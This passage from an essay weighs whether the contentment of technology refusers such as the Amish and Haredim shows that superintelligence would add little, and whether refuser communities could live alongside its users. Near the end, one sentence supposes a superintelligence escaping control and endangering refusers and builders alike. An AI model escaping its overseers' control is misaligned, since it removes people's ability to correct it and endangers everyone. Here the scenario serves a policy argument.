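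The Amish do fairly well on this check. They live among people with cars and smartphones, and many have used both. An 18-year-old quoted in Amish America's *NYT* said that she and her friends loved their way of life but that "a bit of change is good". She doesn't sound like someone who has talked herself out of wanting things. Their schooling is a weakness, though. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that nobody had asked whether a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

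Haredi contentment is harder to interpret because the leaders have an interest in keeping some things from members. Religion News Service reports that rabbis worry about chat groups in which Haredim can criticise them. Outward conformity may also be misleading. At a hearing in 2026, an Israeli judge said that many Haredim carry a kosher phone for show and a smartphone to use. The Haredi party Shas called his remarks brazen (The Yeshiva World, 2026), and he may well have exaggerated.

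People who use a technology also adapt to it. Someone who has carried a smartphone since childhood may be unable to imagine an evening without it, but her attachment is no better evidence about its value than an Amish farmer's indifference. John Stuart Mill proposed trusting people who have experienced both alternatives. Nobody has yet lived with a superintelligence, so nobody can make that comparison, and contentment without one can't show that it would add nothing.

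Contentment is also better evidence about some goods than about others. In 1800 about four in ten of the world's children died before they were five. Parents who expected this could still have called their lives good, but vaccines and clean water would have spared them an enormous loss. By contrast, a family that has tried both visiting and telephoning its neighbours, and prefers visiting, has little more to find out. The Amish are therefore good evidence that people can have friendship, purpose and useful work with far less technology than most Americans own, but poor evidence about the value of cures, which they mostly accept when outsiders offer them.

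### Refusing while others use it

People who refuse superintelligence could perhaps live beside people who use it, so nobody would have to choose for everyone. A programmer quoted by Willison (2026) plans to be "AI Amish", by which he means living roughly as people did in 1980, with cars and electric light but no AI.

In the guaranteed case this seems possible, but the refusers would need much goodwill from others. They would have to keep their land even if others could use it more profitably. Moravec expected robots to displace people through this kind of economic competition, without any hostility. The refusers would also need laws that let them raise children in their own way. In 2013 an Ohio appeals court allowed a guardian to take over medical decisions for a ten-year-old Amish girl whose parents had stopped her chemotherapy. If a superintelligence could prevent nearly every childhood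 death, courts would probably intervene much more often. Also, probably fewer than 85% of young people would stay if those who left could expect to live for centuries.

Whether such an arrangement would satisfy opponents of superintelligence depends on why they object. Someone who makes only the value claim has no reason to want a worldwide ban, because she can have her eighty years of work and friendship in a community of refusers while her neighbours do as they like.

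The duty claim, that no generation may impose a permanent ruler on later ones, is harder to satisfy. Even if a machine governed the surrounding country well, the refusers would run their own schools and farms only because it allowed them to. The Amish similarly depend on legislators and judges for their exemptions, but they can at least vote. People who accept the duty claim would therefore still object to even a generous ruler.

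Living in a separate community would not protect people from a disaster caused by superintelligence. Amish families who refuse to own cars still drive buggies on roads full of them, and some die in collisions. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people who refused to use it as much as its builders, so anyone who opposes it as a precaution has to stop others from building it as well as refuse to use it.

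A world with a safe superintelligence could set land aside for people who don't want it. Supporters of a ban can't offer the other side a similar compromise, because the danger from building a superintelligence would not stay within the area set aside for it. The ban would also bind parents who voted against it because a superintelligence might save their dying child, and it would not comfort them that the Amish are content.
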